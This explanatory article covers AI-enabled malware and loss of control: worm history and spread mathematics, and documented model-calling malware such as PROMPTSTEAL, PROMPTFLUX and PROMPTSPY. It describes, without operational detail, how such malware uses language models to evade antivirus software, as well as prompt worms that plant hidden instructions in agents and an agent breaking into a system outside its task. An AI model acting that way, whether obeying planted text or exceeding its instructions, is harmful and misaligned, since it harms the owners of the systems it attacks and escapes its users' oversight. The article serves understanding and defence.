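# AI-driven malware and the deliberate misuse of AI: how control is lost, known cases and defences

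## What is intelligent malware, and what does losing control of it mean?

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer against its owner's wishes. Intelligent malware is a looser term for malware that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to spread, choose its next step or disguise itself. It is one form of AI misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime or attack others. Someone who gets a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank is also misusing AI, even without malware. Loss of control means that the people responsible for a piece of software can no longer direct, contain or stop it, whether or not a criminal is involved.

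### Basic terms

The familiar kinds of malware differ in whether and how they spread. A *virus* inserts its code into another program and runs when somebody runs that program, so a virus in a pirated game spreads with every copy that friends share. A *worm* copies itself from one machine to another without needing a host program. A worm that enters an office network on Friday evening may reach every computer by Monday, even if nobody opens a file. Plenty of malware does not spread at all. Ransomware, for example, may lock the photos on one family's laptop until the family pays.

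Malware gets into a device either by fooling a person or through a flaw in the software. An *exploit* is code or a technique that uses such a flaw to get in. A *patch* is the software maker's repair, and phone updates usually contain a few. A flaw that has become public is a *known vulnerability*, and attackers can keep using it for as long as some owners put off the update. A *zero-day* is a flaw that someone exploits before a patch exists, so even an owner who installs every update immediately has no patch against it.

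Once inside, malware often waits for instructions from a *command server*, a machine through which an attacker controls infected computers. Defenders try to find these servers because shutting one down can cut the attacker off from thousands of infected computers at once.

A *language model* is a system that produces text or code in response to text. Today's chatbots are built on language models, and can write a letter to a landlord or a program that sorts holiday photos when asked. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can take a series of actions towards a goal, such as comparing trains, filling in the booking form and putting the trip in a calendar.

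Many of the most capable models run only on computers that their makers control. Other software reaches them through an *API*, a paid online connection. When the chat window on a shop's website answers a question about a late parcel, the shop has probably sent the question to an AI company and passed on the reply. The AI company can watch that traffic and cut it off. The term *safeguards* covers the company's monitoring, filters and account bans, as well as the model's trained refusals. For example, a chatbot may decline to write ransomware, and the company may then close the account of a customer who keeps asking.

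Most of this does not apply to an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download its files, alter them and run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. It adds that users can strip the model's safeguards more easily and run it where no provider is watching.

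### Four degrees of AI involvement

"AI malware" covers programs that have little in common, so it helps to sort them by how much of the attack the AI carries out.

The low end of the range is ordinary malware written with AI help. A person asks a chatbot to write or repair some code, and the finished program contains no AI and behaves like any other malware. The help changes who can write malware and how long the work takes.

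*Model-calling malware* sends requests to a language model while it runs and acts on the answers. It gets commands from the model instead of carrying them in its own code, as ordinary malware does, and the commands may differ from one machine to the next. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) treats this as a new phase, distinct from the use of AI as a coding assistant. It identifies PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine, as the first such malware the team saw in a live operation. Bengio and colleagues note that malware relying on an outside AI service stops working properly once the provider suspends the attacker's account.

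In an *agent-conducted break-in*, an AI agent carries out much of the attack. A person names the target and may step in at only a few decisions, while the agent surveys the network, tries a weakness, reads the error message and tries something else. The agent does not copy itself, and it can work from the attacker's own computer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that serves as a common reference in the security industry. Every observation fitted an existing category. But the catalogue had no entry for what set the most dangerous attackers apart, which was their use of an agent that combined techniques and changed course without human help. The new element is who coordinates the techniques, so a list of them is a poor measure of how far AI has taken over an attack.

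An *AI-run worm* is a worm in which an AI agent chooses and writes the attack on each new machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so it stops spreading when all the machines it can reach are patched against them. An AI-run worm can examine each machine and tailor an attack to it. A *prompt worm* is different because it infects AI agents themselves, using text that makes an agent carry out hidden instructions and pass the same text on to other agents.

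Most of the AI malware that researchers have collected so far is far less advanced than the worm. For Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), analysts at the security company Palo Alto Networks gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI, including programs that merely borrowed the name of an AI product. Only 12 were found on computers running the company's protection software. The vast majority of the samples were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* likewise places most activity in the early stages of its own maturity scale, where people and conventional tools still do much of the work. Both companies sell protection against malware and have no commercial reason to play the threat down, so the low count is fairly credible. But it can miss some uses of AI, because code that a chatbot helped to write may bear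 no trace of the chatbot, and an agent working from the attacker's side may leave no sample to collect.

### Where the concern came from

In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) observed that researchers had published hundreds of papers on how to build a safe machine but, to their knowledge, none on how somebody might build a malevolent one. Computer security specialists, by contrast, had long published attacks as well as defences so that defenders would know what to expect. Pistono and Yampolskiy distinguished AI that becomes dangerous by accident, through a bug or a badly chosen goal, from AI whose designer means harm. They used the name Hazardous Intelligent Software for malware with real intelligence, and gave an artificially intelligent virus as an example. Their list of those who might want such software included militaries, monopolists, doomsday cults, and criminals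 who would like a machine to bear the risk and responsibility for them.

The paper contains no experiments, and much of it concerns a hypothetical superintelligence. Its most practical passage is about whether AI code should be open. Pistono and Yampolskiy distrusted secret, proprietary code because they thought it gave malevolent projects ideal cover, but they conceded that distributing AI code widely could let people without much skill turn a safe product into a dangerous one. They did not know how to resolve this problem, which now also applies to open-weight models.

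Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) limited the subject to technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Its central argument is economic. An attacker normally has to choose between scale and quality. A fraudulent email sent to a million people costs almost nothing but rarely works, while a letter researched for one victim works far better but takes hours of skilled labour. If software can do the research and the writing, the attacker no longer has to choose. More people can then carry out good attacks, and it becomes worthwhile to target victims who previously weren't worth the effort.

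At the time, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though they warned that an outsider would struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a criminal group releases ransomware called WannaLaugh and keeps supplying it with new exploits found by automated search. The ransomware infects a poorly protected household device, then spreads to phones and laptops that join the same wireless network. Tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each. The epidemic ends only when software makers send out a countermeasure that breaks into infected machines to clean them, wrecking millions of devices in the process.

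The same paper discusses a real case that is more directly relevant to control. Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, targeted computers with no outside connection, so it could not receive commands once it had infected them. Brundage and colleagues saw a use for AI in such places, where no person can steer the malware. This would appeal to an attacker, but the attacker would also be unable to order the malware to stop.

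### What it means to lose control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by adjusting or halting it. Their main definition of loss of control is that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The definition in their glossary is slightly milder, requiring only that there be "no clear path" to regaining control. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that no existing system could cause such a loss of control, partly because agents lost track of what they were doing during long tasks. They also reported that the length of task an agent could manage had been doubling about every seven months, so their judgement was bound to become outdated quickly.

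This is a high bar, and the word "anyone" matters a lot for malware, because an AI that robs banks for a gang is still under the gang's control. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat malicious use as a separate class of risk, but allow that a person could direct an AI to undermine human control.

Other definitions are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, varying in severity and in time, so even a chatbot bypassing one of its own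 restrictions technically counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked in AI research and other safety-critical industries and found no shared definition clear enough to act on.

With malware, much of the confusion goes away once it is clear who has lost control, because there are several candidates.

People who release malware may be unable to recall it. The author of a worm can regret it within the hour, but by then there are copies on other people's machines. A company that publishes an open-weight model may likewise be unable to recall the files. This kind of loss of control can happen even if the AI has no ambitions of its own. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more general point that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it.

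An agent may act outside its instructions. Its user asks it to finish a task, and the agent breaks into a computer that nobody mentioned while working on it. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is one example. The user meant no harm and may learn of the break-in only afterwards.

In other cases, the user keeps full control while everyone else loses it. For example, a criminal runs an altered open-weight model at home, and it does what the criminal wants. The company that trained the model cannot switch it off, and defenders cannot keep up with the attacks. The strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is too narrow for malware because it excludes this case, in which the people whose job was to prevent the harm can no longer do so.

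One of these situations can turn into another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly agentic AI as one route to loss of control. In that case, someone releases the system on purpose and nobody steers it afterwards. Intent and control are separate questions, and any combination of the two is possible.

| | The people responsible can still stop the software | They cannot stop it |
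|---|---|---|
| **Someone intends harm** | Misuse alone. A fraudster writes fake bank letters with a chatbot, and the provider notices and closes the account. | Misuse and loss of control together. A criminal releases a worm and cannot recall it, or runs an open-weight model that its maker cannot switch off. |
| **Nobody intends harm** | Ordinary use. An agent tests a company's own defences and halts when told to. | Loss of control alone. An agent with a harmless task breaks into a system outside its instructions. |

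A single piece of malware can also move from one cell to another during its life. Suppose a gang steers a worm through a command server and the police seize the server. If the worm can spread without orders, it keeps spreading, and neither the gang nor the police control it. This can happen without AI, as it did in 1988, when the Morris worm spread out of control on the internet decades before large language models existed.

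## Have worms escaped their makers before?

Several worms have spread beyond their makers' control, and none of them contained AI. The earliest, Creeper, did no harm. Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American research company BBN, wrote it in 1971 as an experiment in moving a program between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that copied itself. No more than 28 machines on the network could run Creeper, and their operators had agreed to take part. Tomlinson also wrote a program called Reaper to delete it.

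In December 1987 a student at the Clausthal University of Technology in West Germany wrote Christmas Tree EXEC, a program that drew a Christmas tree on the screen and then sent itself to everyone in the user's address file. It could spread only if people ran it, which they did because it looked like a greeting from someone they knew. It paralysed several international networks, including IBM's.

### The Morris worm

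Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on 2 November 1988 to show how weak security was on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. The worm got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, moving between computers that accepted each other's users without a password, and guessing passwords.

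Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so each copy checked whether the next computer already had it. Morris realised that administrators could block the worm by making an uninfected computer answer "yes", so he programmed it to install itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He also expected surplus copies to disappear when machines were shut down, which typically happened every week or two. But he underestimated how often copies would test the same computer. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in one night. If they had all got through, the one-in-seven rule alone would have put about 32 copies on it.

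Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped to fight the outbreak, found further faults in the code, which he describes in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). One copy in seven never checked for others, and copies that were due to quit first spent a long time guessing passwords. On a busy machine the check could fail, which made the overload worse. At the University of Utah, the load on the machine that linked the campus to the internet rose to 100, compared with a normal level below 10. Princeton's main computer crashed soon after midnight.

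This is the clearest case of an author losing control, because Morris tried to stop the worm within hours and failed. When he realised what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. explaining how to stop it. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message took more than 24 hours to circulate. A group at Berkeley had worked out some initial countermeasures by 5 a.m., but many sites had disconnected from the network for safety and couldn't receive them.

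According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers. That number is uncertain, because Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled that someone had guessed that the worm reached a tenth of the network. Most sites were clear after two days, and the worm apparently did no permanent damage, though GAO thought a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive. Each affected site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it.

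A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It was the first felony conviction under that law. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service, a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause the loss as well as to enter the computers. The Second Circuit held that intentional access without authorisation was enough, so losing control of the worm was no defence.

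### How fast a worm spreads

Many worms pick addresses at random, and their early spread resembles that of an infectious disease. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe it with a standard equation from epidemiology:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, and dI/dt is its growth rate. N is the number of machines the worm can infect. The contact rate, β, is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. It starts close to 1 and falls towards 0 as more of the worm's attempts reach machines that already have it.

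At the start I/N is almost zero, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = βI. The number infected then grows exponentially as I(t) = I(0)e^(βt), where I(0) is the initial number. It doubles when e^(βt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2/β, or about 0.693/β.

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, provides real numbers. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch had existed since the previous year. The whole program was 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take one second. That makes β equal to 0.693/8.5, or about 0.082 per second, which is 4.9 per minute. (The paper itself gives a rate of 7 per minute, but this is the number of doublings in a minute.)

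Suppose one machine has the worm at the start and N is 75,000, the minimum number that Slammer infected. The full solution of the equation is

I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt))

The equation predicts that half of the machines are infected after 138 seconds and 90% after 165 seconds. The real worm took longer, but passed 90% within ten minutes. Its copies sent so much traffic that they competed with each other for network capacity, and growth slowed after about three minutes. Because the equation treats β as constant, it works well for the early stage but overestimates the speed later.

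The same simplification affects estimates for Code Red, which infected about 360,000 web servers in July 2001. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the equation to the worm's traffic and concluded that it had found nearly all the servers it could infect before it stopped spreading. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, added congestion and people's countermeasures to the model and estimated that the worm had found only about 60% of them. Their model also explains why the worm's traffic fell during the last few hours, which the simple equation cannot.

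The Slammer worm had no code to steal or destroy anything, but its traffic alone was enough to cause cancelled flights and failed cash machines. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) say it also affected data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began blocking the worm within an hour, which eased the load on their networks but was too late to protect the vulnerable machines.

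### What patching and isolation change

For a worm that picks addresses at random, β depends on N. An infected machine sends r probes per second, and there are 2^32 possible addresses in the older internet numbering system, about 4.3 billion. Each probe therefore has a chance of N/2^32 of finding a vulnerable machine, so

β = rN/2^32

Early on, each machine infected by Slammer sent an average of about 4,000 probes per second. With N at 75,000, the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The worm's investigators suspected that it could infect somewhat more than 75,000 machines, which would explain the difference.

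Patching lowers both N and β, because it leaves fewer machines to infect and the worm takes longer to find each one. The table applies the equation to a worm that probes as fast as Slammer and starts from one machine.

| Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| 37,500 (half patched) | 17 seconds | 5 minutes 12 seconds |
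| 7,500 (nine in ten patched) | 85 seconds | About 23 minutes |

Patching nine machines in ten would have spared 67,500 owners, but the rest would still have had less than half an hour before infection. Code Red provided a natural test of the formula. It stopped spreading on 19 July 2001 and started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues found that its rate had dropped from 1.8 to 0.7 new infections per hour for each infected machine. The code was the same, so they inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between.

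The effect of isolation depends on which machines are isolated. Taking a healthy but unpatched machine offline removes it from N until somebody reconnects it. Blocking the worm's traffic lowers β because fewer probes arrive. Limiting how quickly each computer can contact new addresses could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but it would still spread exponentially.

If defenders disconnect or clean a fraction γ of the infected machines per unit of time, and nearly all the vulnerable machines are still uninfected, the number of infected machines grows at a rate of (β − γ)I. The outbreak shrinks if γ is greater than β. Zou and colleagues describe the corresponding threshold in a classic epidemic model, below which no outbreak occurs. To shrink the outbreak, defenders would have had to disconnect or clean infected machines within an average of about 12 seconds for Slammer and about 33 minutes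 for Code Red.

People cannot respond at the first of those speeds, and they were far too slow for the second. It took sixteen days to patch most of the machines exposed to Code Red. The simulations in *Internet Quarantine* suggest that containment must start automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the routes between networks, which would be hard for any patching and isolation policy to achieve.

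### Stuxnet

Stuxnet had a much narrower purpose than Slammer. The worm was built for Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. It may have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, discovered it in June 2010 on a customer's computers in Iran. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

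The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm spread through USB sticks and local networks, using four Windows zero-days. Its makers evidently tried to limit what it could do. A copy on a USB stick would infect only three computers before deleting itself, and the worm had an end date of 24 June 2012. The sabotage code ran only when it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

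Even so, the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The three-computer limit applied only to USB sticks and did not stop the worm from spreading within an office network. The limits on the sabotage code worked far better, and most of the accidental victims suffered little more than the cost of cleaning up. The worm's makers lost their secrecy, however, and anyone could now study the weapon.

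There are two accounts of how Stuxnet spread beyond its target. American officials told David Sanger of *The New York Times* that an error in a new version had let the worm move onto an engineer's computer at Natanz, and from there to the internet. Symantec's evidence supports a different explanation. The worm recorded the machines it had infected, and Symantec used these records to trace some 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran. These appear to have been outside companies that the attackers hoped would carry the worm into the plant. If so, the worm did not have to escape from Natanz, because it had been spreading outside from the beginning.

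### WannaCry and its accidental off switch

On 12 May 2017 the ransomware worm WannaCry began locking files around the world and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. IBTimes UK's *How global WannaCry ransomware attacks were culled by this accidental hero* linked the worm to attack tools from the US National Security Agency that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

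Britain's National Health Service (NHS) was one of WannaCry's best-known victims, though not a specific target. According to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report*, the worm affected at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and other care trusts, plus 595 family doctors' practices. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The NHS's technology agency had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had.

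WannaCry stopped spreading after a British security researcher registered a web domain. Before doing anything else, each copy of the worm tried to contact this domain, which had a long, meaningless name, and continued only if it got no answer. The researcher describes that day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). Healthcare Innovation's *How One Cybersecurity Expert Worked Out a “Kill Switch”* adds that he had registered several thousand similar domains, a routine way of studying malware, and did not yet know what this one would do.

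Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows for certain why the check was there. IBTimes UK relayed a report that the attackers had wanted a way to stop the worm. Darknet (2017), a security blog, said it was more likely that they were trying to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware on an isolated test computer that answers every request, so a reply from a domain that does not exist would reveal the test. Both explanations are possible, but the design was a mistake either way, because the check relied on one fixed domain name that anyone who examined the code could register to stop the worm.

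Registering the domain stopped only copies of the worm that contained that name and could reach it, and it did not unlock anyone's files. Three days later, Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new sample with a different domain. Check Point registered that one too, and saw about one connection per second. If the worm's makers had not made a similar mistake, defenders would have had to rely on patching and disconnecting computers.

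### NotPetya

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used its update system to deliver the worm to customers. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence, but Russia denied responsibility. The worm displayed a ransom demand but had no working means of restoring the files, even for victims who paid.

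NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, and it also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers. One unpatched machine could give it an administrator's password that worked on hundreds of patched ones. Patching is therefore less effective than the simple formula implies, because N also includes machines without the original flaw.

NotPetya spread through the networks to which each infected computer was already connected, rather than searching the internet at random. It still got out of Ukraine, because a multinational's Ukrainian office was often on the same private network as its headquarters. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck lost several hundred million dollars. The White House estimated the total damage worldwide at more than $10 billion.

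It is harder to say whether this counts as an escape. The attackers may have welcomed damage to foreign companies that did business in Ukraine, or not cared about it. But the worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, and it is hard to see why Russian military intelligence would have wanted that. After choosing where to release the worm, the attackers had little control over where it spread.

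### Why the authors could not stop them

A worm's author can build in a way to stop every copy at once. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described experimental worms that did useful work on office computers. One night they left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. They stopped it with a precaution they had built in, a message sent over the network that told every copy to quit. This worked because they ran the network and nobody was trying to block their message.

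A criminal or a spy has a reason to leave out a message that stops the worm, because defenders could copy it. Morris made his worm harder to switch off for this reason. Each copy of a worm also carries everything it needs to make the next one, so arresting the author or seizing the first machine does not stop the worm from spreading. Timers are not reliable either. Code Red was programmed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July, but some infected computers had the wrong date. According to Staniford and colleagues, these machines kept the worm going until its schedule allowed it to resume in August.

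Worm authors also have no realistic place to test a worm before they release it. A laboratory with twenty computers would not have shown Morris how often thousands of copies would visit the same machine. Mistakes can also make a worm spread less than intended. The first version of Code Red gave every copy the same list of supposedly random addresses, so the copies kept attacking the same computers and the worm barely spread. Somebody corrected the mistake, and the next version infected hundreds of thousands of servers in a day.

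The reach of a worm depends less on its author's intentions than on how many computers share a weakness it can exploit. Slammer's author did not need to know anything about the airlines and emergency call centres it disrupted, only that many organisations ran the same database software. A worm can spread further by carrying several methods of attack. Nimda, released in September 2001, had at least five, one of which used back doors left by an earlier worm. But the author still has to choose those methods in advance. An AI-run worm, such as the one researchers in Toronto tested in a laboratory, does not have that limit, so repairing any single flaw would protect far fewer machines.

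## What does malware that calls a language model do?

Malware that calls a language model contains requests written in everyday language. It sends them to the model and runs the commands or code it gets back. The rest of the program is usually conventional. It still has to get onto the computer, and it normally sends whatever it steals to a server or account that the attacker controls.

### The request cycle

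*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of the cycle. The researchers built a laboratory prototype at New York University (NYU) to test whether a language model could run a ransomware attack without human help.

The program splits the attack into small tasks, such as listing the files on the computer. For each task, it sends the model a written description and the information it has already collected about the computer. The model returns code, and the program runs it. The program then sends the results back for the model to check whether the code worked. If it didn't, the model returns an explanation of what went wrong and a new version of the code. If it did, the program moves on to the next task and includes the results in its next request.

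The prototype surveys the computer, picks out valuable files, attacks them and writes a ransom note that mentions them. The model also chooses the type of attack. It nearly always chose theft on a personal computer, encryption on a company server and destruction on an industrial controller, as the researchers had expected. The same program behaved differently on each machine because the model received different information.

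Most malware of this kind found outside the laboratory is simpler. It may send a language model one or two fixed requests and run the replies without checking them.

### What the attacker gains and loses

Security software recognises a lot of malware by comparing files with code it has seen before. This works less well if a model writes new code for each victim and the file contains no harmful commands before the program runs. The malware's requests to the model can also look innocent, because many legitimate installers download a file and open it. A model that receives only a request for code to do this has little basis for refusing.

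But an analyst can find the text of the requests in the file, often next to the web address of an AI provider, so an attacker who hides the commands may give defenders something else to look for. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research arm, has released CAIRN, a research toolkit for finding such traces (Fetterman, *Introducing CAIRN*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), the toolkit needs only data about a file and doesn't have to run the malware.

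Network traffic can also reveal the malware, because an unfamiliar program would not usually need to contact an AI provider. This clue is weaker in an office where many programs have built-in chatbots.

The models' answers are also unreliable. Raz and colleagues tested two open-weight models on 30 sets of files, ten for each type of machine. Each set had ten sensitive files hidden among hundreds of harmless ones. The larger model identified 69% of the sensitive files and the smaller one 63%. However, the larger model often refused to read them. On the company server, it completed that step in only 10% of runs, compared with 100% for the smaller model. The smaller model made more coding mistakes.

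These failures add up over a long attack. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all of them is the product of their success rates. For the seven steps on the company server, this gives

larger model: 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.08

smaller model: 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 ≈ 0.50

So the less capable model would have finished the whole attack about six times as often, because it refused less. This estimate is rough, because the steps are not truly independent and ransomware can do serious damage even if one fails. Newer models would presumably make fewer coding mistakes, but that alone would not stop them from refusing.

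The laboratory test also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The researchers put the prototype on each machine themselves, and it did not try to evade security software or spread to other computers.

### PromptLock, the ransomware that had no criminals

The same prototype caused a false alarm. On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had found the code on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus programs. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the NYU team had uploaded it there. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned two days after its announcement that the malware was a research prototype.

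ESET was more careful than many who repeated the news, because its announcement already described PromptLock as a proof of concept. After hearing from the researchers, ESET said their prototype closely resembled the samples, according to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025). It still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a reasonable description of the technology, but no gang was behind it and it had no victims.

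A file's presence on VirusTotal shows only that somebody uploaded it. The uploader could have been a victim, a researcher or the malware's author checking whether antivirus programs would catch it. The origin of several of the other samples is uncertain in the same way.

### PROMPTSTEAL in Ukraine

PROMPTSTEAL has much stronger evidence of real use. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named it LAMEHUG, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026) lists both names for the same malware.

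On 10 July 2025, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attackers had taken over existing email accounts and posed as ministry officials. Security Affairs' *LameHug* adds that the malware came in an archive that looked like a ministry document, and that CERT-UA found two versions that took the data in different ways. CERT-UA linked the campaign to the Russian state hacking group APT28 with moderate confidence. MITRE's catalogue also attributes it to APT28, but does not qualify the attribution.

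The malware posed as an image generator. While the victim typed in requests for pictures, the malware used Hugging Face in the background to send its own requests to a version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One request was for commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the malware ran the commands it received without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server.

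APT28 could easily have written these commands in advance, because the requests and the job were fixed. The model therefore added little to what PROMPTSTEAL could steal. It probably served mainly to keep recognisable commands out of the file. The group evidently thought the approach worth pursuing, since Google later found new samples with better disguises and a different way of communicating with the attackers.

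### PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE

PROMPTFLUX, which Google discovered in June 2025, used a language model to disguise itself. One component, which its author called "Thinking Robot", periodically prompted Google's Gemini model for code that antivirus software would not recognise. Another version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. Each rewrite would keep the instructions for making the next one, so the program could continue changing indefinitely.

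PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network drives. It used the model to disguise itself, not to find a way into each new machine. The program was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that would have replaced the old code with the new, and had limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device or a network.

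HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, used Gemini to write code that would download and start a second piece of malware, then ran that code in memory without saving it as a file. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the request to Gemini would probably not look malicious by itself.

Google suspected that one person or a small group was behind HONESTCUE and was still at the proof-of-concept stage. A single VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples, possibly to see which ones antivirus programs would detect. The developer also tested the malware through the chat service Discord, which Google took as a sign of limited skill.

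### PROMPTSPY on a phone

PROMPTSPY, Android spyware that ESET described in February 2026, made better use of what a model can do. Android malware often has to press buttons on the screen, but their positions vary between phones. CyberInsider notes that malware that presses fixed positions may work on one phone and fail on another.

PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a written description of the screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. It carries them out and repeats the process with each new screen until it has pinned itself to the list of recent apps. According to The Hacker News (2026), this makes the app harder to close. PROMPTSPY's spying functions are conventional, and it can record the screen, take screenshots and capture the data that unlocks the phone. It also puts an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing the button does nothing.

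ESET's Lukáš Štefanko said that AI played only a minor role in PROMPTSPY but could make it much more adaptable, Computer Weekly reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group re-examined the malware in May 2026 and found that AI's role could grow. The program adds the goal separately to its request to the model, so its operators could probably use the same mechanism for other tasks on the phone.

It is unclear whether PROMPTSPY had any victims. ESET got its samples from VirusTotal and was unsure whether the malware was a proof of concept, according to *PromptSpy is the first known Android malware to use generative AI*. But the malware arrived through an app that imitated an update in Spanish, which suggests that somebody had real targets in mind. OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026) says the targets were mainly users in Argentina,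 though that summary is AI-generated. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store.

### Four models and a vote

A later sample gives the models more control over the attack. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency that Cisco Talos made public in September 2026. The program prompts four commercial models to choose its next step from a fixed menu, which includes stealing data and keeping the malware on the computer. It takes the option with the most votes and breaks ties by giving priority to DeepSeek's model, then Qwen, Mistral and Gemini.

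CLOSEDQUORUM needs no orders from a person or an attacker-run command server. But the models choose only among functions its author wrote, so it has less freedom than the NYU prototype. SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reports that Talos could not confirm any use against real victims and that the sample contained dummy API keys. With those keys, it could not have consulted the models.

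| Malware | What the model does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL (LAMEHUG) | Writes commands to collect information and copy documents | Used against Ukrainian government bodies |
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrites the malware to disguise it | Experimental and unfinished |
| HONESTCUE | Writes code that fetches and starts more malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Works out where to tap on a phone's screen | Spanish-language lure, but the extent of use is unclear |
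| PromptLock | Plans and writes a ransomware attack | University prototype |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Votes on the next step | Sample with dummy keys and no confirmed victims |

### How Google's account changed

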